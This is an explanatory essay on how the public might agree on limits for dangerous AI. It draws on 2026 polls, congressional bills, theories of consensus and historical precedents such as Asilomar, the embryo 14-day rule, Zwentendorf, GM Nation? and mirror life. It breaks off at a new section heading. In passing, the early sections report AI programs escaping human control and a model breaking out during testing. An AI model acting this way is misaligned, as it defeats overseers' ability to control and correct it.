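# Building public consensus on which AI technologies are too dangerous to develop and deploy without control

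## What it means for a public to agree that a technology is too dangerous

Public consensus on dangerous AI is the extent to which people agree that nobody should build or release certain AI systems without control, or at all. Societies have reached such agreements about some weapons and chemicals. The argument about AI moved into everyday politics in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned in a viral post that the technology could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic is one of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, responded by repeating their calls for the United States and China to slow development together.

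In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Lawmakers, however, did not agree on what to limit. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor. One would make developers disclose information, report incidents and submit to outside audits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence,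 which it defines to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

*Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift over regulation within the industry as well. When President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, Huang put the call on speaker and Trump told the crowd, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." Trump also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese state media called the push an American containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

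The systems at issue are already very capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that by November 2026 publicly available models were improving rapidly at the kinds of work that go into AI research and development, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that some of their programs escaped human control.

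### Four meanings of consensus

People who say "the public agrees" about AI may mean any of four things, and a society can have one without the others.

The simplest form of public agreement is majority support, which means that more than half of a representative sample gives the same answer to a question. Pollsters can measure it cheaply, but the total doesn't show who disagrees.

Cross-group agreement is a stricter standard, which requires most people on each side of a relevant divide, such as party, class or nationality, to hold the same view. Suppose 1,000 voters are split into a camp of 600 and a camp of 400. If 540 people in the larger camp and 160 in the smaller one favour a ban, a newspaper can truthfully report 70% support. But only 40% of the smaller camp favours the ban, so its representatives have good reason to fight it. If the same 700 supporters were instead made up of 420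 from the larger camp and 280 from the smaller one, support would be 70% in both. Readers who saw only the total could not tell these two cases apart.

In a survey by the pollster AP-NORC, Democrats and Republicans differed more on whether AI is moving too fast than on whether it should stay under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats held the view in the headline, but only about half of Republicans did. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found similar agreement on a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted. The parties in the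 AP-NORC survey agreed less on aims that may compete with control, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China.

People in such a coalition don't need to have the same reasons. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on principles of justice among people whose wider beliefs conflict, and something similar can happen with AI. A driver who fears losing work and a biologist who fears engineered viruses can both want limits on AI, but they may disagree about a bill that addresses viruses and not jobs.

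Expert agreement concerns what specialists conclude from the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is one large attempt to establish it. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one person to the advisory panel. The report proposes no specific policies, as CADE noted in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Experts can therefore agree about the evidence and still leave open how much risk is acceptable.

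AI researchers and the public may disagree about whether a technology should be built at all. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports surveys that asked both groups whether they agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that actually feels something. About 17% of the researchers agreed and 59% disagreed, while 41% of the public agreed and 31% disagreed.

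Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision they voted or argued against. They study this acceptance separately from opinion on the decision itself. For instance, the research project behind PRIO's *Losers' Consent* compared how winners and losers judged the political system in 18 older and 15 post-Communist democracies. The National Civic League's *Why Even the "Losers" Embraced the Outcome* describes a 2023 assembly of about 100 people in which the losing side accepted the result.

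According to a 2005 study quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank, the losers of an election must accept the decision and be willing "to play again next time". The second condition is hard to meet for AI. People who lose an argument over motorway speeds can campaign again next year, but those who believe that a superintelligence could permanently escape control have little reason to accept a vote to build one, because they may never get a chance to reverse it. Supporters of development can make a similar complaint about a permanent ban, since patients may die waiting for drugs that nobody was allowed to discover. A review date would let supporters challenge the ban again, but it would not help opponents after a decision to build if they are right about the danger.

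### What a limit applies to, and how strict it is

Two people can agree that a system is "too dangerous" when one means developing it and the other means deploying it. Development covers training and modifying a model, and deployment covers its use by customers or the company's own staff. A rule on public release can address fraud by customers or bad medical advice from a chatbot. It does not address thieves who copy an unreleased model, or a model that breaks out during testing, as happened in some of the incidents of 2026.

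The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that members of Congress put forward in December 2026, would apply controls earlier. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and regulators could cap the growth of capabilities during development.

Limits differ in strictness too. Suppose a company trains a model and discovers that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.

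- Under a ban on developing such models, the company has broken the law by building it, and no benefit the model might bring makes it legal.
- Under a moratorium, the company must stop until a stated condition holds. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Sanders, works this way: it would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI.
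- Under a licence, the company must apply for permission, and a regulator may refuse. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval of this kind before a company releases an advanced model.
- Under a duty to test, the company must look for the danger and usually report it, but may then go ahead unless some other rule lets an official intervene.

State AI laws have so far been relatively lenient. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

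These categories blur once someone has to define proof of safety. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, by a group of advocates, proposes that developers show in advance that a system will not cross a red line, meaning a use or behaviour that the rules forbid whatever its benefits. It also concedes that the makers of many current language models probably cannot show this. If that is right, a strict enough licensing standard would exclude all of those developers and amount to a ban. A moratorium would also amount to a ban if nobody could meet the condition for ending it. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% said that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. Depending on how much proof is required, those respondents endorsed anything from a short delay to a permanent ban.

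### Why agreement is hard to reach

Some of the harms have not happened yet. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, who used to direct emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI the way people judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. But airlines have a long record of crashes and safe flights. There is no such record for the worst outcomes people fear from AI, and waiting to collect one would defeat the purpose of preventing them. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government may act too late if it waits for that evidence, but acting early may mean forbidding something harmless.

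Experts also disagree about how much time there is. The international report, from February 2026, left open whether progress towards 2030 would slow, level off or accelerate. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

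Developers hold most of the information that could settle such disputes. METR's evaluators had a high level of access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, even from a safety point of view, but it leaves outsiders to take the conclusions largely on trust, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The companies also have their own interests at stake when they warn about AI. Analysts and former government evaluators thought that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the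 terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Finally, the people who gain from AI are often not the people who bear its risks. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC survey, could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. The haulage company would keep the savings, and Theusch would lose a job. A similar divide exists between countries. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, but that is easier to believe in the country that is ahead. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the proposal looked like an attempt to keep a vanishing market lead.

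### Whether the public or specialists should decide

The argument for involving the public begins with consent. A person who has never used a chatbot could still die in a pandemic that someone engineered with an AI system's help, and it is hard to justify imposing such a risk on people without asking them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that consent includes the power to revoke it, so people need a way to raise problems with systems already in use. Defenders of delegation can reply that no state asks everybody about every risk. Governments license medicines and power stations without a referendum, and refusing a technology also imposes risks on the patients it might have cured. On their view, an elected legislature that can appoint and dismiss regulators provides as much consent as is practical.

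Public involvement may also make a limit more legitimate and easier to enforce, because people who had a hearing are more likely to accept and obey a decision they opposed. Public obedience matters less for frontier AI than for seat belts, because only a few companies build these systems and inspectors can monitor them whether or not the public supports the limit. Public acceptance matters more for keeping a law in force when a government changes or a recession makes growth look urgent. It would also matter for obedience if dangerous models began to run on equipment that many people own.

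Some people would leave the decision to specialists. This is a form of technocracy, which Bertsou and colleagues describe as decision-making led by experts, in a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Expertise helps with the technical questions of how likely a harm is and how to test for it. Even METR's evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers, looking at the same evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a voter with little time is unlikely to do better. But a career in machine learning confers no special authority on how much of that harm to accept, or in return for what. The gap between researchers and the public over AI with feelings looks more like a disagreement about what to accept than a public misreading of the data.

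The other complaint is that public opinion is too unstable to base a law on. Many people have thought little about AI, and their answers can change with the wording of a question, which is a problem for anyone who wants to turn a poll directly into a statute. But the share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good hardly changed between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026, while the forecasters revised their views sharply within three months. If people's opinions are unstable because they know little about AI, that is a reason to brief them before asking.

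Most people do not seem to want to do the technical work themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled American adults for its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). They most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth. However, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that voters agreed little on who should regulate AI, though eight in ten favoured a careful approach.

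The most defensible arrangement is probably for specialists to measure the risks and for the public, through its representatives, to decide how much risk is tolerable. Keeping the two jobs separate will be hard. For example, the SAFE AI Act would let a federal body require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of frontier AI development, and the officials deciding what counts as meaningful would be making both a technical and a political judgement.

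## How earlier technologies were judged too dangerous

Societies have already made such judgements, which are partly technical and partly political, about other technologies. Biologists made the first decisions about gene splicing themselves. Britain referred embryo research to a committee chaired by a philosopher, and Austria held a national vote on whether to open a finished nuclear power station. Some of the resulting limits lasted for decades, while others changed once people learned more.

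### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain might escape. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, but shelved the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that used bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but researchers seem to have kept to it. It probably helped that several signatories were giving up work their own laboratories could have done.

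The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recorded in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 people came, most of them biologists, and they spent much of their time discussing how to restart the work safely. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matched precautions to each. The lowest level required only good laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks, showers and air pressure that kept microbes inside the room. The scientists also proposed biological containment, using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Riskier DNA required stricter physical containment,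 weaker bacteria or both. A few experiments stayed off limits for the time being, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned the scheme into guidelines with physical containment levels from P1 to P4.

By then, people living near the laboratories had begun to take an interest. Harvard wanted to build a special facility for the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held two hearings before overflow audiences. At the second, on 7 July 1976, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

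The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people advised him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected the idea because he thought it would tend to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead named nine lay members, who had two months to decide whether the research might harm the city's residents, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*.

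In January 1977 the board, which by then had eight members, recommended letting the research go ahead under extra safeguards. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, thought the board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, was the only person at the council meeting with a real reason to be pleased. The Harvard biologist George Wald still opposed the research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had asked to extend the moratorium by 90 days and got 30. In February the council adopted the board's proposals and rejected Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city's rules went further than the federal ones. According to the National Library of Medicine, they put representatives of laboratory technicians on the research oversight committees and required safety measures for workers.

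The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day (2026) credits the debate for the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, and *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the record of a workshop, similarly credits the stability that local rules gave firms such as Biogen. Harvard and MIT would have attracted such firms anyway, so the ordinance may be only part of the reason for the boom.

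Starting in 1978, the NIH several times relaxed the federal limits that came out of Asilomar, because neither experiments nor experience had shown the harms people feared.

### The 14-day rule for embryos

In vitro fertilisation produced its first baby in 1978. The technique also left doctors with living human embryos in the laboratory, and religious groups and opponents of abortion objected to experiments on them. An American advisory board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, and a British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. The rule, as stated in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, is that nobody should grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears.

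The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Before it forms, an embryo can still split into twins, so one can argue that no single individual exists yet. That gave the 14-day limit some basis in biology, but the committee could have chosen other landmarks. Warnock wanted a number of days because a law has to be certain, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. An inspector can count days in a laboratory's records without having to decide whether an embryo has reached a certain stage of development or when a human life begins.

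The 14-day limit was also a compromise. It gave researchers two weeks to study embryos and firmly assured people who disliked the research that it would go no further. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* points out that in 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days, so the limit ruled out no research that was possible then. It cites Insoo Hyun and colleagues, who call the limit "a public policy tool" for making room for research while respecting people who disagree about embryos.

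Even so, the compromise took six years to become law. Some members of Warnock's committee dissented. In 1985, a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research won a large majority at an early stage in the House of Commons but ran out of time. Members of the public could write to the committee and lobby their MPs, who passed the limit in 1990. The limit spread well beyond Britain. It never became law in the United States, but scientists there still use it as a guide (Baker Institute, 2022).

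In 2016 two research teams kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day limit. Until then, nobody had been able to keep embryos alive long enough to break it. A member of the Warnock committee, writing for the Progress Educational Trust, conceded that this strengthens the slippery-slope objection. Opponents can now say that the rule survived only because researchers lacked the technique, and that researchers will push for a longer limit now that they have it.

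Many researchers have pushed to extend the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab. Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* lists proposals that range from adding two or three days at a time to doubling the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took experiments past 14 days off its list of forbidden practices and left them to case-by-case review. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a 28-day limit. A longer limit appeals to scientists because, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, they know very little about development between days 14 and 28, and studying it could help them understand miscarriage and congenital disorders. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* adds that many researchers always saw the number as an arbitrary concession, made when pro-life views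 were strong.

MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* replies that the committee's own reasoning does not justify going that far, because even on generous estimates an embryo can't split into twins after about 21 days. The article favors banning the research altogether. The limit now has critics who want it extended and critics who want no such research at all, and an arbitrary number is hard to defend to either group. But any replacement would be partly arbitrary too, and 14 days has the advantage that people already accept it. The Nuffield Council has been using public dialogue in its review of the rule, which it describes in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

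### Zwentendorf

Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was finished and had all its permits when Austrians voted against switching it on. *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, says the best argument for opening it was that so much money had already been spent on it.

Small local groups had raised the alarm by holding marches and public discussions and writing to newspapers. In 1977 the conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant. The governing Social Democrats still backed it, but their own youth organisation proposed a referendum, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed, and hinted that he would resign if voters rejected the plant. That gave conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power a reason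 to vote no.

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, according to the plant's *The year 1978*. Fewer than 15,000 people could have reversed the result by changing their votes. Regulators elsewhere were starting to express reactor safety as numerical goals, but Austrian voters could only choose yes or no.

Parliament banned nuclear power that December. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election. In 1980, supporters of the plant collected more than 400,000 signatures to reopen the question. The owners agreed to liquidate the company only in March 1985, after total costs of 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to *After the referendum*, from the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the argument.

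Austrians now tend to regard opposition to nuclear power as part of the national character, but the 1978 ban passed by a bare majority. Broad consensus came afterwards, helped by the political parties and the Chernobyl disaster. This may encourage people who want limits on AI, since it suggests that a narrow win can grow into consensus, but they would be unwise to rely on it. If Chernobyl had not happened, or if the plant had been running for ten years by then, Austria might well have gone the other way.

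### GM Nation?

By the late 1990s, campaigners and newspapers had turned genetically modified (GM) crops into a national dispute in Britain, and supermarkets were taking GM ingredients off their shelves. The government sponsored a public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, called the debate an unprecedented experiment for the country. Ministers promised to consider the public's views alongside expert advice, but did not promise to follow them.

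Denmark had been putting such questions to small lay panels since the 1980s. *GM Nation?*, held in the summer of 2003, was open to anyone. People could attend a meeting or fill in a feedback form on paper or online. About 37,000 forms came back, according to The Open University. The organisers also recruited ten discussion groups, excluding anyone who knew much about the controversy or had a part in it. Each group met twice, so that the organisers could compare these people with those who had volunteered.

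The people who chose to take part were not typical of the public. Notes from the Birmingham meeting, which the campaign site GMWatch published in *UK GM debate*, estimate that about 60% of the audience represented interested groups such as biotech companies, organic farmers and Friends of the Earth. On the forms, well over 80% of people said they would not be happy to eat GM food.

A team of independent evaluators suspected that the forms exaggerated public hostility, and commissioned the pollster MORI to check. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, compared the forms with the answers of a representative sample of 1,363 people. In the MORI survey, 36% opposed GM food overall, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). That figure isn't directly comparable with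 the one from the forms, because being unhappy to eat something is different from opposing it. But Pidgeon and colleagues also asked both groups equivalent questions, and concluded that the forms did not fully represent the public, many of whom were ambivalent.

A random sample of 1,363 people can measure public opinion better than 37,000 forms that people chose to send in. Suppose 36% of the population opposes GM food, and opponents are five times as likely as everyone else to send in a form. For every 100 people, opponents then have a weight of 36 × 5 = 180 and the rest a weight of 64, so opponents send 180 of every 244 forms, or about 74%. Collecting a million forms would not bring this figure any closer to 36%. The random sample would usually come within three percentage points of the true figure.

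The forms showed that many people cared enough to write in, which matters to politicians. The organisers also reported that members of the discussion groups grew more worried as they learned more, so self-selection can't explain all of the unease. But in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a UK House of Commons committee called the exercise "an opportunity missed". It blamed the government for providing too little money and time, which meant that much of the scientific and economic evidence appeared too late for the debate.

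In March 2004 British ministers rejected a general ban on GM crops and approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain therefore went without the crop, although neither the public nor the government had decided that it should be banned.

### Mirror life

Mirror life does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so they might not detect it. Most antibiotics would probably fail against it too.

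In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out this danger in the journal *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that scientists had discussed the idea informally for decades before anybody assessed the risk thoroughly. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) reports that some of the 38 had worked on mirror life before deciding against it. The US National Science Foundation had given $4 million to a project to build mirror cells as recently as 2019.

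Scientists quickly agreed that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement to that effect in February 2025, at a conference marking fifty years since the original Asilomar conference and held at the same place. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, by some of the people behind the statement, says that to their knowledge all research aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. The conference did not adopt the statement as a common position. It accepted any proposal that at least 10% of those attending endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Several American funders have since refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended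 a precautionary global moratorium.

Governments have done less. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found growing agreement among scientists but few commitments on policy. According to *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, Carnegie convened an international group in 2026 to recommend policy commitments, and its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has proposed a global forum to define red lines, according to the United Nations University. Others have suggested a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention. As of February 2026, the major scientific bodies had not declared even a voluntary moratorium, and the public has had almost no part in any of these efforts.

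It is much harder to agree on which steps towards mirror life should be off limits. Mirror molecules on their own are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. The dispute is mostly about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a working mirror version could make many of the other parts a mirror cell needs. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop suggested that making one might be a red line, but one view there was that it was too early to settle on any measures. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept them for manufacturing if nobody ever put one into a cell.

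Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works with mirror proteins, said in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". If the line is that close, one small breach puts everyone in danger. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) records that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation, preferred clear and narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks. But a narrow line may leave all the preparatory work legal.

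Some experts doubt that mirror organisms would be dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on the handedness of their target. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has offered grants for experiments on both questions without building anything close to a mirror organism. That seems the right response, and there is time for it, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away. The European Commission's ethics advisers nevertheless argue in *Advances and risks in mirror life research* (Ethics Advice Mechanism) that the time to discuss stopping points is now, because the work advances gradually from drugs to genomes to whole organisms.

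### Four features compared

The cases differ in how many people could have built the technology, how easily an outsider could check whether the limits were being followed, how much money was at stake, and what people could use instead.

| Case | Developers | Checking the line | Commercial stakes | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Dozens of laboratories, many with the same public funder | Possible inside a laboratory, hard from outside | Small, but large within a few years | Weakened bacteria, which made most of the work safer |
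| Embryo research | A small number of specialist laboratories | Easy: count the days | Small at first | Younger embryos, until researchers needed older ones |
| Zwentendorf | One company | Easy: the plant runs or it doesn't | About €1 billion, mostly already spent | Hydropower, coal and imports |
| GM crops in Britain | A few seed companies, but many possible growers | Tests can detect the genes, but pollen spreads | Large for seed companies | Conventional crops |
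| Mirror life | Few able to try, none known to be trying | Clear for a whole organism, disputed for the steps before it | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules |

Five cases that differ in many ways can't show which feature matters most, but having a substitute seems important. Austrians who voted against Zwentendorf still had electricity, and British shoppers had plenty of other food. WHO says chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. The 14-day rule came under pressure when embryo researchers no longer had a substitute, because they can't learn what happens in the third week from younger embryos.

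Money mattered less in the vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant than one might expect. Most of it had already been spent, and no rival company stood to gain from the plant's closure. An industry will fight restrictions harder when it expects large future profits and its companies fear losing them to each other.

Timing may matter as much as any of the four. The embryo rule and the agreement on mirror life both came before anyone could do what they ruled out, so hardly anyone had to stop what they were doing. But setting a limit that early runs into the evidence dilemma.

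Frontier AI has few developers, which makes it easier to control, though that may change as costs fall. It does badly on the other features. An inspector can't see a model's dangerous abilities by looking at a data centre, and the companies expect enormous profits. Narrower AI systems could replace general ones for some purposes, such as designing proteins, but nobody knows how much of the benefit they would provide.

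### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want scientists to take the lead on a new risk often point to Asilomar. Geoengineering researchers met there in 2010 to discuss rules for their own field. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute developed the Asilomar AI Principles at a conference there, one of which is that developers should avoid racing each other at the expense of safety. Unlike the 1975 Asilomar statement, the principles do not specify which experiments need which precautions.

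Historians have been less impressed by the original Asilomar conference. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board and later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, criticised the organisers for setting a narrow agenda that left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The *Summary Statement* gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with "the potential biohazards of this work", and expresses confidence that the techniques will prove useful. Because laboratory accidents were the only topic, better laboratories were the obvious answer, and hardly anyone was there to ask whether the work should go ahead. Nearly everyone who voted on the rules was a scientist, and many hoped to use the technique. Civil society groups made much the same complaint about the anniversary conference in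 2025, and GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports their demand that scientists not regulate themselves.

In the organisers' defence, they raised the alarm about their own work before it had hurt anybody, and they let journalists watch. A wider agenda might have produced no agreement in four days, whereas the narrow one led within 16 months to federal guidelines tied to funding. The government could loosen those guidelines as evidence came in. Scientists also did not have the final say, as Harvard's dispute with the city of Cambridge showed.

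The lack of a subsequent epidemic, which defenders also cite, is weaker evidence for Asilomar's precautions than it seems. If recombinant DNA was never very dangerous, as the NIH came to believe about most of it, there would have been no epidemic even under much worse rules. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on precautions and keep to them, but not that those precautions would have contained a serious danger.

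Asilomar has further problems as a model for AI. The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, but no public body pays for most frontier AI. The *Summary Statement* says that the new techniques had no practical application yet, so few people at the meeting stood to lose a business. Asilomar also left out deliberate misuse and the effects on society, which are a large part of what worries people about AI.

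The 1974 letter may be a better precedent than the conference, because its signatories stopped first and then asked everyone else to join them. The joint slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want commits neither company to anything until others agree. Unlike Berg, they have a commercial reason for this, since a company that waits alone could lose its customers and investors, perhaps to a less careful rival. A biologist who waited eight months risked losing credit for a discovery.

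The Cambridge case is more encouraging about the public's role. A group of residents without specialist training listened to scientists who disagreed with each other, took longer than the city had planned, and produced rules that the council adopted and the laboratories could work under. The city could enforce those rules because Harvard was not going to move, whereas an AI company can train its next model in another state or country.

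## How much risk is too much: numerical limits

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or change. Regulators of reactors and chemical plants often have to set one, because no engineer can promise that a plant will never kill anybody. The Dutch government chose to work with risk levels because it could never rule out disasters, as Jongejan explains in *How safe is safe enough?* (2008). The residents who reviewed gene splicing in Cambridge, by contrast, never had to say what chance of an epidemic they would accept.

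### Inferring a limit from past behaviour

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths. If so, the death rates of familiar technologies already show how much risk people will accept, and nobody needs to ask them. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

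For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure and compared it with the benefit, measured by what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes. He separated voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, from those people have little say over, such as electricity generation. At similar levels of benefit, people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they had chosen. The risk they accepted also rose steeply with the benefit, increasing about eightfold when the benefit doubled.

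A power station therefore had to be far safer than a ski slope. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people (quoted in Khlaaf and Myers West, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). He thought this was about the everyday risk that people normally accept. He also proposed a design target at least a thousand times lower.

The method assumes that people who live with a risk have agreed to it. Many asbestos workers did not know what they were breathing in, and a family living beside a refinery may be unable to afford another house. The answer also depends on how one measures exposure. If a train and a plane are equally deadly per hour, but a journey takes six hours by train and one by plane, the train is six times as deadly per journey. Skiing, unlike nuclear power, is voluntary, but skiers also know the danger, and accidents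 usually kill them one at a time, so the factor of 1,000 may reflect those differences as much as choice.

For AI, a more basic problem is that trial and error only works if people survive the errors. The nearest precedent is perhaps the risk of nuclear war, which societies have lived with for decades, though hardly anyone would take this as proof that societies find it acceptable.

### Asking people directly

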